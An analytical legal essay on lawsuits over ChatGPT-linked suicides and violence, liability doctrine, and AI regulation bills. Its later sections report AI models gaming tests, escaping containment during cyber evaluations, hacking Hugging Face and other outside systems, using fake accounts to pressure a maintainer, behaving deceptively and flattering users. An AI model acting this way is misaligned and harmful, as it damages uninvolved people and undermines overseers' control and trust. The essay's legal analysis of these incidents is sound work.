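The largest group of chatbot injury suits is against OpenAI. In his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases from several California courts as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments, though the cases can still have separate trials.

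By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The claimants' lawyers had told the court in July to expect 50 or more. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years.

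OpenAI supported coordination. Two claimants opposed it: the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The Raines had sued in August 2025, before the others, and the order paused legal challenges to every complaint until the courts assigned a coordinating judge. The prospect of delay may explain their opposition.

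The order did not decide whether any claim was valid, and the words "Product Liability" in the title do not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

A memorandum by the claimants' lawyers describes the first eight cases, all of which concern the GPT-4o model. Five involve deaths, and two of the people who died were minors. The claimants allege design defects and failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence, as well as violations of California's unfair competition law. Four of the suits also allege that OpenAI broke the state's criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. A claimant can use the breach of a safety law to help prove negligence, even if no prosecutor brings a charge.

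The lawyers blame five features for making users dependent on ChatGPT. The right-hand column applies Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas to each.

| Feature blamed | Design or ideas? |
|---|---|
| Memory that keeps intimate details from earlier conversations | Design, since it works the same way whatever the subject |
| Human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy | Disputed, since they consist largely of words, but Garcia's similar claim survived |
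| Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and affirm their feelings | Disputed, since it comes from training but appears only in the replies |
| Encouragement to keep talking | Mostly design, though some of it consists of wording |
| Availability at all hours | Design, but also a benefit to people who have nobody else to talk to |

The Raines also blame the written instructions OpenAI gave the model. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI originally required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation and let users feel heard. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead.

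If the Raines can prove this, it may be their best evidence of a design choice, because employees wrote the instructions and changed them on known dates. The family says OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but there is also a safety argument for the change, since a flat refusal can leave someone in distress with no response. Internal documents might show which reason mattered more. The family also says in the complaint that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the February change. That fits their account, but his use could also have risen because his condition was getting worse for other reasons.

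### OpenAI's defences

If ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims fail and the families have to prove negligence. OpenAI's position has some support in California from *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), in which a trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim after finding that Facebook was more like a service than a product. But another judge could easily distinguish ChatGPT, which generates the replies itself, from Facebook, which connects users to one another.

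OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company attributed the death to his misuse of the platform. OpenAI said he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

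A user's breach of the terms of use is a weak defence to a design claim if the company could foresee it. Teenagers often ignore such terms, much as carpenters remove blade guards. The chatbot's repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, especially against the claim that the company failed to warn. That advice would count for less if other replies in the same conversations undermined it, as the family alleges.

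A further obstacle is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. California recognised an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) for cases where a defendant's negligence causes a mental illness that leaves the person unable to resist the impulse. This may be one reason the lawyers' memorandum alleges an "AI-related delusional disorder" in each of the eight cases. To use the exception, the families would need psychiatric evidence that ChatGPT caused the illness and did not merely respond to one that already existed.

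OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counselling. That concern applies less to a company that sells subscriptions and can test its software on thousands of simulated conversations before release.

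### What the *Lyons* order decided

The son in the First County Bank case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, also took his own life. His estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause her case because of the similar one in state court.

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. A design might encourage violence towards others but not self-harm, or the reverse, and OpenAI might have known about only one of those risks. The order dealt with whether two courts could hear related cases at the same time, not whether ChatGPT is a product, was defective or caused either death.

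The two courts could now reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and many of the same conversations. Coordination was supposed to reduce that risk, but a California state judge cannot add a federal case to the coordinated proceeding.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

When a ChatGPT user attacks someone, the victim never agreed to OpenAI's terms and had no chance to read its warnings. That removes some of the company's defences but raises the question of whether it owed the victim any legal duty.

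*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, suing on behalf of a victim, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

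American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, except in certain relationships, such as when a therapist's patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI can argue that it is not a therapist and that no employee was reading the conversation. The plaintiff has a better argument if she focuses on the design. Judge Conway found in *Garcia* that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, and bystanders can sue over defective products. But the plaintiff would still have to connect a design defect to a crime that someone else chose to commit.

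Families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the danger.

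A duty to report might also discourage monitoring. A company that never looks for dangerous conversations can't be accused of ignoring one, which is a version of Ramakrishnan's objection to liability. A court could avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a reasonable developer would have looked for. It would then have to consider the harm from false alarms, since many people who discuss violence with a chatbot are writing a novel or are afraid of someone else.

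### Section 230 and the question of authorship

Section 230's immunity covers only information that someone else provided, and under the statute anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information is a provider of it. A company whose model composes a new answer therefore seems to be at least partly responsible for creating that answer. OpenAI could reply that the answer comes from the user's prompts and from text that other people wrote. That argument would be most convincing if ChatGPT had only reproduced a web page. Character Technologies might have had a somewhat stronger claim to immunity than OpenAI, because its users wrote many of the character descriptions.

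A company that defends a chatbot's words as its own protected expression can't easily invoke Section 230 by saying that someone else created them. Goldman notes that Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, so it didn't have to say whether it was the publisher. Claimants avoid Section 230 by suing over features such as memory and age checks, which involve no third-party content.

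### Proving that a safer chatbot would have helped

The families, like Florida in its own suit against OpenAI, may need to identify a concrete safer design. National Law Review doubts that the usual analysis fits a model's behaviour. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words.

A claimant may not need to know why the model gave a dangerous reply. Experts could replay part of the conversation on the original model and on an earlier version, a competitor's model or the same model under different instructions, and count the dangerous replies. Suppose the original model gives eight in 100 runs. If a safer version gives two in 100, it prevents three quarters of them and would probably have prevented the one in the case. If the safer version gives five, it prevents only 37.5 percent. The claimant would then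 fall short of the usual standard of proof, although Herbosch's loss-of-chance rule would allow partial compensation.

Real conversations are harder to replay, because a user who got a different first answer would have written a different second message, and some of these conversations lasted for months. Even a clear difference between two models would not show whether the dangerous reply caused the death. And a version that ends every conversation about sadness might produce fewer dangerous replies while not helping many people it could have helped.

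Design defect claims are easier to prove in California than in most states. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would then have to justify GPT-4o's design, including the features that allegedly made users dependent. This burden applies only in strict product liability claims, so OpenAI has a strong reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

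### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Families can win without a ruling that a chatbot is a product. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict rested on negligence, not strict product liability, so the jury did not have to find that a social media platform is a product.

The verdict doesn't bind the judges or juries in the ChatGPT cases, and the evidence will be different. Lawyers can describe endless scrolling or notifications without mentioning what anyone posted, but sycophancy is visible only in what ChatGPT writes. That may give OpenAI a better free-speech argument than the social media companies had. Its Section 230 argument is weaker, because ChatGPT writes its own answers, while Meta and YouTube mostly distribute what other people make.

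Proving negligence also takes more evidence from inside the company. The claimants' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight ChatGPT cases for trial would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

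## General-purpose models: incidents, tests and the limits of the legal categories

A product safety case usually starts with the product's declared use, the standard it had to meet, the version that caused the harm, and the company that made it. For a general-purpose model, all four can be hard to identify. In 2026 such models also broke into outsiders' computers during tests, before any customer was involved.

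### What the usual questions assume

The robot arm in the machinery example had one job, so an examiner could check whether it stopped before touching someone. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why there is no equivalent check for a model that writes children's stories and drafts legal documents. The stories may be unsuitable for children, while the documents may contain invented facts or expose a client's secrets. Wang and colleagues describe rules that cover all uses as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules have to leave out the details that make each use risky, so they can refer to little except technical properties, such as the computing power used in training.

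Software that finds tumours is easier to test than a general-purpose language model, because anyone with the same diagnosed scans can repeat the developer's count of its mistakes. A language model first learns to predict missing words, which doesn't give evaluators a comparable set of correct answers to check. They instead use sets of questions meant to measure abilities such as reasoning, but a good score is weak evidence of how the model will answer a pharmacy's customers.

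The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had designed their software to recognise the test and cheat. Because the cheating was deliberate, prosecutors had someone to charge, but a model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

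It isn't always clear which version to test, either. A business can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on its own examples, without knowing how the developer built it. Even new instructions can change the model's behaviour considerably. A test of the original model may therefore miss a danger that appears only in the pharmacy's version.

Suppose a developer supplies a model, a software firm fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines, and a pharmacy puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The chatbot then tells a customer to take a dangerous dose. The customer could sue the developer as a component supplier, as Garcia sued Google. But Wang and colleagues point out that the law on components assumes each one stays separate from the finished product. An engineer can remove a brake from a car and examine it, but can't easily separate the developer's training from the software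 firm's.

The customer still has someone to sue, because product liability generally lets her claim against everyone in the chain of sale and leaves them to divide the damages among themselves. But if the defendants blame one another, experts will have to work out how each change affected the model, which could cost more than the claim is worth if the injury is modest.

### Knives, telephones and computers

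Defenders of existing law can answer that it has long dealt with general-purpose tools, such as knives and computers. The rules on foreseeable misuse and negligence apply whatever the tool's purpose.

The foreseeability of these harms is a good argument that existing product safety law already covers AI. A developer can predict that some users will be suicidal and that others will want help with a crime, even if it can't predict every conversation. A company that tests its models for hacking ability also can't easily claim that hacking was unforeseeable.

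The law usually protects the makers of general tools, which weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient for general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes organised by phone, nor computer makers for harm that someone plans on a laptop. If courts treated models the same way, existing law would cover them but rarely hold their developers liable.

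Models also differ from these tools in ways that support holding their developers more responsible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, refuse requests and change it quickly, which a knife maker can't do after selling a knife. A model's dangers can be less obvious to its user than a knife's, and a model can carry out a task by itself. Wang and colleagues also think developers should remain responsible for some later harms, because developers control the core system and other companies depend on them.

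Their main recommendation still partly supports people who prefer existing law. They want regulators to focus on applications and consequences, as sector laws on credit or medicine already do. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules about its use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. The incidents disclosed in July 2026 are a difficult case for rules about applications, because the models caused harm during testing.

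### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI was testing whether several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, communicated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. They obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

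The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so their later attacks did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

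OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model did not know existed.

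When there were signs that their targets were real, one of the three models carried on, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That is reasonable given what the company had told the models, but it doesn't explain why the first model carried on after identifying its target as real.

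In the third case, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

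All three tests were supposed to make AI safer, and a ban on testing dangerous abilities would leave developers unaware of them. But the tests also created risks for people who had not agreed to take part. The tested models were also more dangerous than the versions customers use. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents, so testing only the public version would not have revealed this danger.

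### The Hugging Face break-in and the five questions

The rules on conformity assessment and recalls had little to apply to, because Hugging Face had bought nothing and the main model was not for sale. Product liability has a similar limit. Ramakrishnan lists models used only inside a company among the situations that product liability covers poorly.

Negligence law does not depend on a sale. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that it may apply because OpenAI chose to run powerful models with safeguards disabled, the environment failed to contain them, and an uninvolved company was harmed. The law therefore covers the incident, but through one of its most general rules.

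There is no harmonised standard for containing an AI agent, so a court would have to decide what a reasonable laboratory would have done. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts expect such cases to depend on whether the developer took precautions against foreseeable harm. The evidence on foreseeability looks bad for OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage, then made repairs and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of what the agents had been doing. A jury might accept this, or might think the leaders should have known what their colleagues had seen.

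OpenAI could also point out that Anthropic's tests had failed to keep models off the internet. If industry custom set the standard of care, as the Chamber of Commerce argued in Tesla's appeal, similar mistakes by two leading developers could help both of them. But Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, called letting the agent get so far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

The companies were slow to detect these incidents. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but the company found nothing until it began its review on 23 July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the incidents. No rule equivalent to NHTSA's order on crash reports required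 either developer to look for such incidents or report them to a safety regulator.

No safety regulator ordered a correction either. OpenAI voluntarily isolated the research model, delayed training runs and tightened its test environments. California's suit could eventually produce a court order, but the state filed it four months after the break-in.

Compensation would be uncertain even if OpenAI was careless. Hugging Face's losses were probably costs such as staff time and repairs, and American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial loss between strangers. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would help Hugging Face. OpenAI could easily pay for damage on this scale, so the problem of limited assets hardly arises.

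### Who accesses a computer when an agent does it

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and some victims can sue. The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied it to an AI agent for the first time on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

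Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant, then sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order.

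Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court first found that only the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon's servers. The court then rejected the argument that Perplexity was using the assistant as its tool. It held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant itself cannot be the one accessing Amazon because the statute refers to access by a person. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

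EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September, the full court refused to rehear the case and sent it back to the trial court, Everything-PR reports.

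The ruling makes sense for a shopper who asks an assistant to find a kettle, but it depends heavily on how Perplexity built the product. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. An agent that ran on the company's servers could buy the same kettle and expose the company to more legal risk, although the difference would not matter to Amazon or the shopper.

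The court's reasoning is hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because no outside user was directing OpenAI's agents. The agents were also working from OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI is more plausibly the party that gained access than Perplexity was in its case. Yet nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents are not people under the Act. A court could therefore find that an intrusion happened but that nobody committed the offence. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company can be liable under the Act in such a case, a question the Ninth Circuit did not have to answer.

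The United Kingdom may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence if the developer was negligent or reckless. The UK's computer misuse law dates from 1990, when few people expected software to find and exploit weaknesses by itself.

The Ninth Circuit expressly left other claims open, including tort claims, so its decision doesn't stop a victim from suing for negligence. According to ZwillGen, the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents. Courts still have much to decide, even where an old statute seems to apply.

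### Corrections that depended on the company

Developers can correct a model quickly when they want to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that it had no specific test for this fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because a small trial with users had gone well.

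Few physical products could be withdrawn in days. But a formal recall, like Waymo's over school buses, would also have let a regulator check the remedy. OpenAI published an explanation of what went wrong, but it chose what to include. Families suing the company over GPT-4o say that sycophancy was a more general fault in the model, so withdrawing one update may not have removed the danger, and no safety agency was responsible for finding out whether it had.

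In September 2026 OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

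Shelving a model costs money, so this is evidence that a developer may hold back a dangerous product without being ordered to. Existing law may have contributed, since OpenAI was already facing Florida's suit and scrutiny over Hugging Face. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. A competitor could have released a similar model without breaking any general American rule on how much deception is acceptable. Boeing had far more outside supervision during the 737 MAX's certification, and commercial pressure still influenced its safety decisions.

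Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made a similar point in a letter to the Senate, writing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most risk management was still voluntary.

Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have a copy. A recall order could stop the developer from distributing the model further but could not retrieve those copies, so checks before release are more valuable for open models.

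### What the European AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem of intended purpose by regulating the model itself. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This information would help the software firm in the medicine example understand the model it was buying, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for the overdose.

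Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can now also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, including one behind a general-purpose chatbot.

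These duties would have only partly addressed the incident at Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's research model, the main cause of the incident, was for internal use, so the Act, though written for AI, probably didn't cover it either.

This threshold, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, can miss dangerous smaller models, especially now that developers get strong results from much less computing power. As a warning, Wang and colleagues cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers switched to using chemicals and radiation to change plants' genes at random, which may be just as risky. AI developers could similarly try to build equally capable models that stay below the threshold.

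### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but members of Congress had three serious proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

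| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Outsiders depend on developers to find and disclose dangers |
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | No agency checks a general-purpose model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, apply government standards and test models before internal use as well as release | No agreed standard exists, and harm can occur before a model is on sale |

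Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It began in July as a bipartisan bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the original would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the original, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though it also includes an emergency power.

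Making dangers visible would have helped after the July break-in, but the bill focuses on much larger disasters. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers a model's development as well as its release, so an internal model could count. Still, a break-in at one company would matter mainly as a sign that something worse could happen. A chatbot that endangers one user at a time would probably fall outside the definition.

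Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a system closer to the FDA's approval process. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But approval would depend on testing, and if models can recognise an evaluation, it may reassure the public without making the models safer. A licence for release also would not by itself prevent an accident during pre-release testing. Dickinson's and Lyons's worries that regulation favours large firms also apply.

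The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, though it is still a discussion draft. The bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under it, Hugging Face would have had a claim that did not depend on a sale, a defective product or a human who meant to hack it. The bill would help victims less after a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay.

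The objection that liability discourages developers from investigating applies here too. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old test records, and a company that expected to be liable for whatever it found might not search. Government evaluators inside the company would reduce this problem, since the developer could no longer keep itself and the regulator ignorant by not searching.

Government testing is also risky, as the UK institute's experience shows. A public agency that runs powerful models with their safeguards off can lose control of them, and a victim may then have to argue over whether the agency or the developer was responsible. The new regulator would also need enough skilled staff, and the FDA has struggled to keep such staff.

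The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues say this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Supporters can argue that no product recall would work against a system that improves faster than people can examine it. Critics can reply that officials would have to measure abilities for which no reliable test exists, and that a limit set too low would delay useful research, including safety research.

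Wang and colleagues' three conditions are a sensible way to judge the bills. The first is met for internal testing, because rules about applications can't prevent accidents that happen before a model has any application. The July incidents show that the danger is plausible and comes from the models' own abilities, but not how severe it could become. The condition that the benefits outweigh the costs is the hardest to judge, since no country has run such a system for long.

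A narrower law might fix some of the same problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, report incidents and preserve the records. One of its supporters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says "no law guarantees" developers can stop a system that malfunctions. Such a duty would be easier to check than a general requirement that a model be safe, but it would do nothing about a failure the developer hadn't noticed.

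Except for the power to issue emergency halting orders, the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. Like the AI LEAD Act, the two bills already introduced will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.
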